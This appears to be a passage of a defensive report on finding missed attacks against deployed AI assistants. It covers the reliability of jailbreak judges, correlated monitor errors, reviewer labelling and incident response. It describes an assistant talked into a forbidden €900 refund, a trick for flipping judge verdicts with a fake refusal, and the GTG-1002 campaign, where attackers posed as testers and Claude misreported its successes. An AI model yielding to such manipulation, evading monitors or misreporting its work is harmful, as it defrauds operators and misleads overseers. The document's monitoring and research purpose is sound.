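Small models can perform poorly as a first filter. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) tested three of them on 596 answers to harmful requests, each answer labelled by three people. The models had to identify the answers that complied with the request, and they found 6%, 17% and 65% of them. At the lowest rate, a model would find fewer than one of the ten attacks in the invented example. A classifier trained for this task found 97.4% of the complying answers, but the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones.

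Gao tested no frontier models and didn't tune the instructions, which may explain part of the low recall. Instructions can change the results a great deal. *JailMeter* (2026) compares several published methods of judging jailbreaks. One had a recall of 26%, probably because its abstract criteria led the model to judge cautiously. Another reached 99% by counting almost any agreeable answer as a successful jailbreak, but only 29% of the answers it flagged were real jailbreaks.

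Training a model can help even more than giving it better instructions. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a small model caught 11.6% of injections before training on the task and 99.4% afterward, with a 2.6% false alarm rate. The detection rate is likely to be lower for attacks that differ from the training examples.

A larger model also missed many attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 91 successful jailbreaks that students had carried out, mostly in Italian, against another model. When GPT-5 was asked to name the techniques, its average recall was between 0.14 and 0.22, depending on how finely the researchers divided the categories. Adding a list of techniques to its instructions raised recall to between 0.20 and 0.26.

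A first reader has an easier job, because it only has to notice that something is wrong. At this task, GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the 91 jailbreaks without the list and 78.0% with it. For 18 of them, it failed both with and without the list. The test included no harmless conversations, so a model that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%.

An attacker can also try to influence the first reader. When Gao added a sentence of refusal before a harmful answer and left the rest unchanged, the small models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. A jailbreak that makes the assistant apologise before it complies could have the same effect. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions to its summarising model secret to make such attacks harder.

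### Shared blind spots

High recall on a general test doesn't guarantee high recall on the attacks that the detector missed. Suppose a model catches 450 of the 500 attacks in the invented example, a recall of 90%. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it will catch about 90 of the 100 attacks that the detector missed. But it may catch all 400 that the detector flagged and only 50 of the other 100. Its recall would still be 90% overall, but only 50% in the unflagged traffic, where the operator needs it.

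The second case becomes more likely the more the model resembles the detector. Two models that learned from similar examples may rely on the same signs, such as the phrase "ignore your instructions", and both will then miss an attack that avoids them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges built from the same model that differed only in their random starting point in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

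A model from another company is therefore a better choice, but not a complete solution. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a test in which nine frontier judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

These results come from tasks such as multiple-choice questions and rating answers, and overlap may be larger or smaller for attacks. The contract test offers some direct evidence. All eleven specialised detectors, which are small trained classifiers, failed on passages that claimed authority over the review without giving an open instruction, while the two Claude models, which are large and general-purpose, caught some of them. But using a different type of model doesn't always help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric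 Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of judge erred in the same places, so adding a second judge helped little.

Overlap between the models' errors also affects false alarms. If GPT-6 Astra read the 100,000 conversations and Opus 5.5 checked the ones it flagged, the two would wrongly flag about 580 harmless conversations, assuming their errors were unrelated. If Astra also flagged every harmless conversation that Opus wrongly flagged, the total would be about 4,000, the same as with Opus alone.

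Having people review only the conversations on which two models disagree saves reading, but it misses any attack that both models judge harmless.

The operator can measure the overlap by testing the first reader on attacks that the detector missed, collected from random audits, user reports and successful red-team attacks. The operator will probably have only a few of these. If the first reader catches 18 of 20, its recall on such attacks could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

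It can also give the first reader evidence that the detector didn't have. A model that sees only the chat about the sofa will probably fail to flag the refund request, as the detector did. If it also receives the warehouse record, it can see that the sofa never came back.

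## Reading a conversation and deciding whether it is an attack

Random audits and targeted searches both end with a person who reads a conversation and labels it. In the absence of a standard, an operator could have its reviewers work in six steps:

1. Establish what the operator allowed. The reviewer opens the system prompt and the rules that applied on the day of the conversation. A refund without a return breaks the rules in one shop and counts as ordinary goodwill in another.
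2. Read the whole exchange in order, including the tool calls and any outside documents.
3. Find where the assistant's behaviour changed. This is usually the first reply in which it did, or agreed to, something it should have refused. The cause is often in whatever came just before, such as a user's message or a web page.
4. Separate the attempt from the success. The reviewer checks the tool's response and doesn't rely on the assistant's words, because an assistant can promise a refund it never pays or send an email it never mentions.
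5. Record the evidence: the rule, the message where the behaviour changed, the tool call and its result, any outside records, and a sentence or two of reasoning. A second reviewer should be able to check the label from this note.
6. Choose one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | Example in the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nobody tried to make the assistant do something forbidden, even if it made a mistake | The assistant refunds the wrong order by itself |
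| Attempt | Somebody tried, but the forbidden action didn't happen | The assistant refuses, or the payment system holds the refund |
| Success | Somebody tried, and the forbidden action happened | The payment system pays |
| Unclear | The available evidence doesn't settle the question | The warehouse hasn't yet checked for the sofa |

Without an "unclear" label, reviewers would have to guess, and the operator would count their guesses as facts when estimating missed attacks. Suppose a random audit of 30,000 conversations finds three attacks and two unclear cases. The operator can report an estimate of 100 missed attacks, based on the three, and add that the estimate would be 167 if both unclear cases were attacks.

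### A refund won by false claims

Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant refund a purchase only after the warehouse has logged the item's return or an employee has entered an approval on the order. A customer asks how long refunds take, and the assistant answers correctly. He gives the order number of a €900 sofa and says the courier collected it on Monday. The assistant looks up the order, finds no return, and explains that it can't refund him until the warehouse confirms the sofa has arrived.

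In his third message, the customer says that the driver's scanner was broken and that Dana from customer service approved the refund by phone. The assistant looks for a note from Dana, finds none, and declines again. The customer stays friendly. He writes that Dana warned him notes take a day to appear, and asks only whether a broken scanner would explain the missing record. The assistant agrees that it would. In his fifth message, he thanks the assistant for confirming the collection and says only the payment remains. The assistant calls the refund tool, enters "return confirmed, approved by staff" as the reason, and the payment system pays out €900.

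A reviewer starts with the refund rule in that day's system prompt. She reads the tool calls along with the messages and sees that the assistant searched twice and found neither a return nor an approval. It refused in its third reply and paid in its fifth, although no new record had arrived in between. The customer had only offered an explanation for the missing note and asked about the scanner. The assistant accepted a possibility when it answered that question, and the customer then treated it as an established fact. The reviewer marks the fourth reply as the turning point and the fifth as the forbidden action. The payment system's response confirms that the money left the shop.

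She still doesn't know whether the customer was lying, so she asks the warehouse, the courier and the customer service team. The warehouse never received the sofa, the courier had no collection booked, and the shop employs nobody called Dana. She labels the conversation a success. If the payment system had held the refund for an employee's approval, she would have labelled the conversation an attempt and noted which safeguard stopped it, because the assistant itself had still given in.

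### An innocent customer who writes the same

A week later, another customer sends almost the same five messages. Her driver's scanner really was broken, and an employee did promise her the refund but forgot to enter it. The assistant refunds her at the same point, and four days later the sofa reaches the warehouse. The right label is "no attack", with a note that the assistant paid without authorisation. The shop has to fix that weakness whether or not anyone exploited it on purpose.

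On the day of the conversation, a reviewer who had only the log couldn't have told the two customers apart. Both were polite and persistent, and both had an explanation for the missing record. Even a false statement doesn't prove an attack, since a customer may sincerely believe that a flatmate handed over the sofa. An invented phone call is harder to explain innocently. The same broken scanner appearing in stories from five accounts is also harder to explain, but a reviewer can find that pattern only by searching other conversations.

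It helps to ask separately whether the assistant did something forbidden and whether somebody tried to make it do so. The log is usually enough to answer the first question, but the second may require records that don't exist yet, such as the warehouse's entry for a sofa still in transit. Until those records exist, the conversation should stay marked "unclear", with a date for checking it again. If the conversation is due to be deleted before then, the operator has to keep a copy.

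People who judge intent from text alone miss some attacks and mistake some honest messages for attacks. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants sorting phishing and genuine emails threw away 66% of the phishing emails and 22% of the genuine ones. Those who were more accurate on phishing emails tended to be less accurate on genuine ones (r = −0.29), so part of their apparent skill may have been general suspicion. A more suspicious log reviewer would likewise catch more dishonest customers but also accuse more honest ones.

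### Uncertain labels in clinical training chats

Trained labellers have had similar trouble with real conversations. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, studied 158 chats from 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students practise on simulated patients. Two annotators independently marked each of the 2,302 prompts as a jailbreak or not. Their broad definition of a jailbreak included messages that became unprofessional or irrelevant as a student tried to steer the simulation off its task.

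The team trained seven classifiers and examined prompts that at least four of them misclassified. Some of the human labels seemed wrong. The annotators had marked "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak, though a doctor might well ask it, and "YEH LET'S GET BUSY SON" as harmless. These examples can't show how often the annotators erred, because the team picked them from the classifiers' mistakes.

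The classifiers also missed students who politely asked the simulated patient for the answers they were supposed to work out themselves. They classified each message by four features, such as professionalism and medical relevance, none of which covered whether the student was following the exercise. A reviewer who looked for rudeness or odd language would probably miss the friendly refund customer too. Reviewers can check a conversation more reliably against a written rule about the forbidden act, such as "pays before the warehouse confirms", than by the tone of a message.

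Nguyen and colleagues also suggest tracking how the likelihood of a jailbreak changes over a whole dialogue. This would suit the refund conversation, because the question about the scanner looks harmless by itself.

### How far two reviewers agree

An operator can test how clear its rules are by having two people label the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. For example, two reviewers might each read the same 1,000 conversations from a targeted search and mark the ones they consider attacks, successful or not.

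| | B marks | B doesn't mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A doesn't mark | 3 | 990 | 993 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

They gave the same answer on 994 of the 1,000 conversations, a raw agreement of 99.4%. This sounds excellent, but nearly all of it comes from conversations that neither found suspicious. Two people who each marked seven conversations at random would also agree on almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

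kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would mark a conversation with probability 0.007 × 0.007, and neither would mark it with probability 0.993 × 0.993, which gives a chance agreement of 98.61%. Kappa is therefore (0.9940 − 0.9861) / (1 − 0.9861), or 0.57, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In practice, B marked only four out of seven of the conversations that A marked, as the first row of the table shows.

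A much lower raw agreement can give almost the same kappa. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers checked a language model's verdicts on whether another model had refused harmless requests, and agreed with 79% of the verdicts. Assuming 50% chance agreement, kappa is 0.58, almost exactly the value for the two reviewers who agreed 99.4% of the time. Raw agreement is therefore of little use without the share of conversations that each reviewer marked.

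Kappa is also unstable with so few attacks. If B had marked one more of the seven conversations that A marked, kappa would have risen from 0.57 to 0.66. An operator should collect several months of double-labelled conversations before concluding that its reviewers have improved.

Published agreement figures for jailbreaks are mostly higher. In *JailMeter*, three annotators reached 0.86 on 100 cases, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed on 93.4% of 700 cases. But these annotators already knew that the request was malicious and had to decide whether the attack had worked. In the refund case, the reviewers' main difficulty is deciding whether the request was dishonest.

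Even a single reviewer can label the same response differently on a second reading. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator judged whether model responses amounted to a breach of the safeguards, then relabelled 124 of them after an interval. Nine labels changed, for a kappa of 0.80. Most of the 124 responses had inconsistent or missing labels from an automated grader, so ordinary cases would probably produce fewer changes.

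The six conversations that only one reviewer marked are the most useful for improving the written rules. A third person can decide each case, or the two reviewers can discuss it, and the team can then add the reason to the rules. The team has to calculate kappa from the labels the reviewers gave before the discussion.

### What the overlap suggests

The same table gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both reviewers missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. B marked four of the seven attacks that A had found. If B catches four sevenths of all the attacks, then B's own seven finds are four sevenths of the total:

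estimated total = 7 × 7 / 4 ≈ 12

Together they found ten (four that both found and three that each found alone), so about two attacks remain among the 990 conversations that neither marked. This estimate assumes that all ten are real attacks. It can't be scaled up to the rest of the traffic, because these 1,000 conversations came from a targeted search.

More seriously, the method assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. Suppose that, besides the 12 attacks, there were eight more like the refund conversation, so plausible that neither reviewer would mark them. The table would be the same and the estimate would still be 12, but the true number would be 20, and each reviewer's recall would be 35% instead of the 57% that the overlap suggests. Attacks that both reviewers would miss always make the estimate too low, so it is best read as a minimum.

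*Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) gives some idea of when misses are shared. In its tests, people looked for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing a T both times is the first miss rate multiplied by the second. If a person always misses the same displays, it equals the first miss rate. Misses were essentially random when the letters were clearly visible, but a mixture of random and repeated misses when the displays were harder. The tests compared two attempts by the same person, but two reviewers with the same training would probably also have difficulty with the same subtle attacks.

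Li and colleagues also reduced such misses by putting yellow boxes around all the letters. The boxes didn't show which letter was the T, but they led people to look at places they would otherwise have skipped. They helped only with faint targets. A log viewer could similarly highlight every tool call and outside document, so that a reviewer doesn't skim past the refund or the hidden instruction. Nobody seems to have tested this on conversation logs.

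### Rare attacks are easy to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained a target, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

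Professionals are affected too. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, a study of breast screening, reports that when 1% of cases contained a cancer, experts missed cancers that experts found when half the cases contained one. The two settings also differed in that the first was part of real clinical work and the second was an obvious experiment, but one would expect people to try harder with patients who seem real.

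In the largest analysis so far, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes of the effect. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence she wants before she reports one. Rare targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but they raised the criterion substantially, by 1.8 standard deviations. If the same is true of log review, a reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless chats can still recognise a suspicious one but needs more evidence before she marks it.

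The shift was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of answering no. Summary feedback after a series of images had no reliable effect, though all six estimates came from a single publication. Log reviewers rarely get feedback on each case because nobody knows the right answers, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the shift for them. The overall estimate may also be too high, since the smallest studies reported the largest shifts.

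All these experiments used images, so applying their results to people who read conversations is an inference. The evidence from text is mixed. In the master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) notes that earlier research found more misses when phishing emails were rare. Wei tried to repeat this with real emails, of which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% were phishing, and found no significant difference in misses, sensitivity or criterion.

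Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students whether each of 240 written statements described a mental illness. For about half of the students, the share of clear cases fell from a third to 4% over the session. Towards the end, these students were more likely to count ambiguous statements as illness, while the others hardly changed. The effect was small, but the task resembles log review more than searching for a letter does, because the students had to apply a vague category to text without feedback. Reviewers who see few real attacks might similarly start to mark pushy but honest customers as attackers.

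An operator therefore can't predict which way its reviewers will drift, but it can find out by having them relabel the same set of old conversations every few months without seeing their earlier answers.

Attacks are also rarer in random audits than in targeted searches. They make up about 1% of the 1,000 conversations from the targeted search, but 0.01% of conversations in a random audit of the invented traffic. That is far below the 2% to 5% that most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text at all, it probably harms random audits the most.

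### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a known attack that the operator places in the reviewers' queue. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it wasn't real, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

The main benefit of seeding logs with known attacks is that the operator can measure reviewers' recall. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 seeded cases, their recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. With 200 cases and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. The operator can use this figure to correct its estimates of missed attacks. The seeded cases have to look like real logs, with complete tool calls and plausible times, and must not be included in the count of attacks found.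 Reviewers should know that some cases are seeded, but not which ones.

Seeded cases may also make people better at finding real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. They found more of these Ts when the series also included 50 extra displays with feedback. About half of the students saw the extra displays in one block, with a T in half of them. The other students saw them as probes scattered throughout the series, each containing a T. Both versions helped about equally, and false alarms didn't increase. In a later experiment with two possible targets and more letters, scattered probes raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

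But the benefit depended on what the probes contained. When participants had to look for both Ts and Os and all the probes were Ts, they found no more Os than without probes. When Os made up just 20% of the probes, participants got slightly better at finding them. Eye tracking showed that participants looked first at letters that resembled the more frequent probe, which may explain this. If the same is true of text, a shop that seeds its queue only with role-play jailbreaks may get no better at spotting false refund claims. It should vary its seeded cases and include attacks that the detector has missed.

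The improvement seems to have come from the belief that targets were more common, and creating that belief in log review would take many seeded cases. In the first experiment, the scattered probes raised the share of displays with a target from a tenth to a quarter. The shop would have to add 320 seeded cases to 1,000 conversations with ten attacks to reach that level. Adding twenty would raise the share only to about 3%. Seeding a practical number of cases will therefore probably let the shop measure its reviewers' recall but not raise it much.

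Telling reviewers that they miss too many attacks may make them flag more conversations without making them better at recognizing attacks. Kunar and colleagues had students look for cancers in breast X-rays and told some of them, regardless of their real results, that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, twice as many as most people. Those students then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling X-rays with cancer from those without. Stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, and it doesn't require deception. The equivalent in log review would be to explain how a missed attack could harm the shop or its customers.

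### Double reading and rotation

In double reading, two people independently judge the same case. Evidence is mixed on whether this reduces misses of rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory test with breast X-rays in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than single readers. Becker and colleagues cite both this result and an earlier one in which a second reader didn't reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. For radiology in practice, Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review*, collected 46 articles in which discrepancy rates ranged from 0.4% to 22%. Second readings by a specialist in the relevant field generally led to changes in many reports.

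Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared double reading with seeded cases, which they call catch trials, keeping the amount of work equal. In double reading, two people judged every image and a third settled disagreements. With catch trials, one person made the first judgment of each image, and the time saved was spent on catch trials that raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe had expected the catch trials to work better.

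The first experiment, which used letters on a noisy background, gave only weak evidence that catch trials improved sensitivity. In the second, participants had to tell blurred discs, which stood for tumours, from sharp ones. Catch trials led them to find more of the blurred discs, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity stayed roughly the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students, and each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers.

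This is consistent with the probe experiments. They compared probes with a single reader who had none, and they used letters that were easy to recognise once seen. A fraudulent refund request differs so little from an honest one that it is more like a blurred disc. If the comparison holds, seeded cases would make reviewers mark more conversations, both fraudulent and honest.

The value of double reading also depends on its purpose. In the invented search, one reviewer finds seven attacks in 1,000 conversations, and two reviewers reading the same 1,000 find ten. If the second reviewer instead read another 1,000 equally suspicious conversations, the two would find about 14. Separate reading is therefore better for catching attackers, as long as there are enough good leads. In a random audit, the operator needs to know how much its reviewers miss, and a second reading of the same conversations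 provides some evidence of that.

A reasonable compromise is to have a second reader check every conversation the first reader marked, plus a random sample of the rest. Few conversations are marked, and checking them protects innocent customers. The random sample can reveal missed attacks, but attacks are so rare that it will contain very few, so seeded cases are still the more practical way to measure recall. The second reader shouldn't see the first reader's labels, since they could influence her own.

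There is less evidence for rotation, in which reviewers regularly change tasks or partners. People usually justify it by arguing that attention declines over time. This decline is well documented in the laboratory, but Kunar and colleagues note that it may not occur when professionals read real breast X-rays. A better reason to rotate log reviewers may be that two people who always work together come to interpret the rules in the same way. Their kappa would then rise even if both missed the same attacks, and a new partner could expose their shared interpretation.

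Specialising may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when one person looked for all of them. In the shop, one reviewer could check outside documents for hidden instructions while another compared refunds with the warehouse records. The shop could combine both approaches by having them swap tasks every few weeks and reread a sample of each other's unmarked conversations.

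## What to do when a missed attack is found

A reviewer who finds a successful attack in unflagged conversations may have found one of many, and the attacker may still be active. The operator has to confirm the attack, stop any ongoing harm, search its logs for related conversations, estimate how far the attack spread, fix the defence, check that the fix works and inform the people affected. These steps overlap because some harm can't wait and some legal deadlines expire within days. For example, a shop shouldn't keep paying fraudulent refunds while it counts them.

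### Confirmation and containment

In the case of the €900 refund for a sofa the customer never returned, a second reviewer reads the conversation and rechecks the warehouse and courier records before the shop acts against the customer. This should take hours rather than days.

In the meantime, the shop can take steps that are easy to undo. It can require an employee to approve every refund, which makes honest customers wait briefly. It can also copy the conversation, and the customer's other recent ones, to a place where they won't be automatically deleted. The shop should wait for the second reading before closing his account or going to the police, because a false accusation is hard to take back.

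The right response depends on where the attack came from. In the bookcase conversation it came from a web page, so closing the customer's account would punish the victim. The shop should block the page and stop the assistant from emailing addresses that don't appear in the customer's account.

A blocked attacker also learns that the shop has noticed him. He may then open new accounts and change his story, which makes the rest of his campaign harder to find. An operator could watch him for a few days before blocking him, but that is hard to justify while the shop is losing money or personal data.

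### From one conversation to a search pattern

To find related conversations, the shop has to decide which features of the first one are likely to recur. Suppose that 60 of the month's 100 missed attacks belong to the refund campaign, that 45 of them ended in a payment, and that about 20,000 conversations a month concern refunds. The shop could search in four ways:

| Feature | What the shop searches for | Matches | From the campaign |
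|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Courier" and "scanner" in the same conversation | 400 | 25 |
| Structure | A refused refund, a new explanation, then another request | 900 | 55 |
| Account links | The same payment card, device or delivery address as the first account | 30 | 20 |
| Tool calls | A refund paid with no return or approval on the order | 180 | 45 |

The shop has to read the matches to learn what belongs in the last column. If the story changes, the wording search fails but the structure search still works. However, the structure search probably needs a language model, and it can also match honest customers, many of whom argue after a refusal. The tool-call search finds every refund obtained in the campaign but misses the 15 failed attempts.

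A small team would start with account links and tool calls, which together give at most 210 conversations to read. Each confirmed attack may reveal a new account or a new excuse, such as a driver who fell ill, that the team can use in another search. The team should stop widening the search patterns when a new round finds only honest customers.

### Avoiding false accusations

Searches for the wording and the structure would also match the customer whose driver's scanner really was broken, and so would the tool-call search until her sofa arrived. The shop should therefore treat a match only as a reason to read the conversation. Before acting against anyone, it needs evidence from outside the chat, such as a warehouse record, and should let the customer explain.

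Links between accounts can mislead too, because flatmates share an address and colleagues may share a computer. Even when an attack clearly came from one account, the account's owner may be another victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who used one company's stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An operator that looked only at the account name would have blamed the company whose key was stolen.

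### Estimating the extent

The shop needs to know how many conversations belong to the campaign, when it began, what it cost and whom it harmed. If the 45 refunds averaged €600, the shop has lost €27,000. The earliest match gives a start date, but if it falls on the first day of the stored logs, the campaign probably began earlier.

The number of confirmed attacks is a minimum. Suppose the searches find 58 of the 60. About 19,000 refund conversations match none of the patterns, and the shop can read a random sample of those. If it reads 1,000 and finds no attack, there could still be nearly 60 more by the rule of three. An honest summary would give both the confirmed count and this upper limit on missed attacks.

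### The GTG-1002 campaign

Few companies publish what they did after finding an attack. Anthropic did in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a campaign that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

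The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Its report says only that the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress more detail that December in a hearing published as House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that Anthropic runs several automated systems to look for suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which search for fixed patterns. Within two weeks of the first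 offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, one of these systems triggered an immediate human investigation. Graham also said that the attackers had spread the work over many accounts and hidden where their connections came from.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Up to about 24 days passed between the first confirmed offensive activity and the end of the investigation, so logs kept for 30 days would only just have covered the campaign.

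The investigators couldn't rely on Claude's reports of success, because some listed passwords that didn't work and others presented public information as important discoveries. Banning the attackers' Claude accounts couldn't undo the successful break-ins. The attackers had used Claude to create a hidden user account in at least one victim's system, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access on to other teams. Only the victims could remove that access, so notifying them was part of containment.

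Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and widened its detection to cover attacks of this kind. It also began to develop early-warning systems for autonomous cyberattacks and new ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. It published no figures on how many of these attacks the improved classifiers catch, or how many genuine security testers they now flag. The number of testers flagged matters because the attackers had posed as security testers.

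### What the account leaves out

Anthropic doesn't say whether human log review played any part in the discovery. According to Graham, the first alarm was automatic and people joined afterwards. The report says the threat intelligence team used Claude extensively to analyse the data. The team's head, Jacob Klein, told the trade publication CyberScoop that usage logs showed the group working from nine to six, with no activity at weekends or during one Chinese holiday (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). So staff studied the times of requests, but nothing published shows how many conversations anyone read. The case is good evidence that an operator can respond quickly to a flag, but not that reading unflagged traffic would have found the campaign sooner.

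The report also omits which system detected the attack, how many accounts the attackers used and how investigators connected them. Security researchers complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Kevin Beaumont said on LinkedIn that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant with the same complaint. BleepingComputer reported, in an article copied in the AI Incident Database, that its requests for technical information went unanswered. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories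 that have agreements with it.

SC Media objected that the report didn't explain how Anthropic had identified the group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the identification. Graham partly answered the first objection in later testimony, citing technical evidence from the attackers' concealed network, their choice of targets and their working hours. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to step in. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement to say that the AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second, rather than thousands per second.

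None of this shows that the campaign didn't happen, but other operators can't build a search pattern from the report because it contains no prompts and no detailed sequence of tool calls. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state-sponsored group would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be noticed. If she is right, attackers who want to stay hidden may go undetected for longer than the two weeks it took to detect this campaign.

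### Repairing the defence

The most reliable fix is often a change outside the detector. The furniture shop can change its payment system so that it releases no refund until the order shows a return or an employee's approval. Then, even if a customer talks the assistant into promising a refund, the system won't release the money without one of these. This wouldn't help with a discount code, because the assistant can give one away in an ordinary message.

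The shop can also use the attacks it found to improve its detector. It can add the conversations to the training examples, write a rule that flags their wording, or give the detector access to the warehouse record. Writing a rule is the quickest option. A rule that flagged every conversation with both "courier" and "scanner" would catch 25 of the 60 attacks, but it would also flag 375 honest customers a month.

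Training the detector on the missed attacks can make its recall look higher than it is. Suppose the shop trains it on the 58 attacks it found, and the new version flags all 58. Recall on last month's 500 attacks seems to have risen from 80% to nearly 92%. The next month, the same attackers send another 60 conversations with new excuses, and the detector catches 15 of them. If it still catches 400 of that month's other 440 attacks, its recall on the new attacks is 83%.

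Testing the repaired detector on the 58 conversations won't show whether the repair worked, because the detector was trained on them. Holding 20 of them back from training helps only a little, since they come from the same people and use much the same excuse. A better test uses conversations from a different campaign, or new versions of the attack that colleagues write without seeing the training examples. Those versions should change the excuse, the order of the messages, the language and the product.

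Attackers can automate this kind of variation. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuilt it until it no longer was. Those products scan for malicious programs and don't review conversations, but an attacker could use the same process to reword a refund request until it evades detection.

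The team should also rerun its old tests, because adding new examples can make a detector worse on other inputs, as Tehabsim and colleagues found. Running the new version in shadow mode on ordinary traffic would then show how many false alarms it raises.

### Why a fresh random audit is needed

People who write variants of an attack already know the original, so their variants may not show what the repaired detector misses in real use. To find out, the team needs to audit a new random sample of conversations that took place after the repair and that the repaired detector didn't flag.

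The shop would learn almost nothing from a small audit of all traffic, because such a sample would probably have contained no attacks even before the repair. It can learn more from a separate random sample of the refund conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 of the month's 20,000 and find no attack, the upper bound is about 20 missed attacks, compared with 60 before. This assumes they recognise every attack they read.

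Even that result may mean either that the repair works or that the attackers left after the shop closed their accounts. The shop therefore needs both the audit, which shows how many attacks still get through, and the tests with new variants, which show whether the detector would catch the attackers if they came back. It should also keep auditing all traffic, because the next campaign may have nothing to do with refunds.

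### Whom to inform

The shop should tell affected customers what happened, which of their data left the company and what they can do about it. It should also tell its model provider, which may see the same method at other companies. For some incidents, the law requires a report to an authority:

| Law | Who must report what | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies responsible for personal data: breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | National data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
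| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| US state breach laws | Companies holding residents' data: exposure of listed types of data | The residents, and often the state's attorney general | Varies by state |

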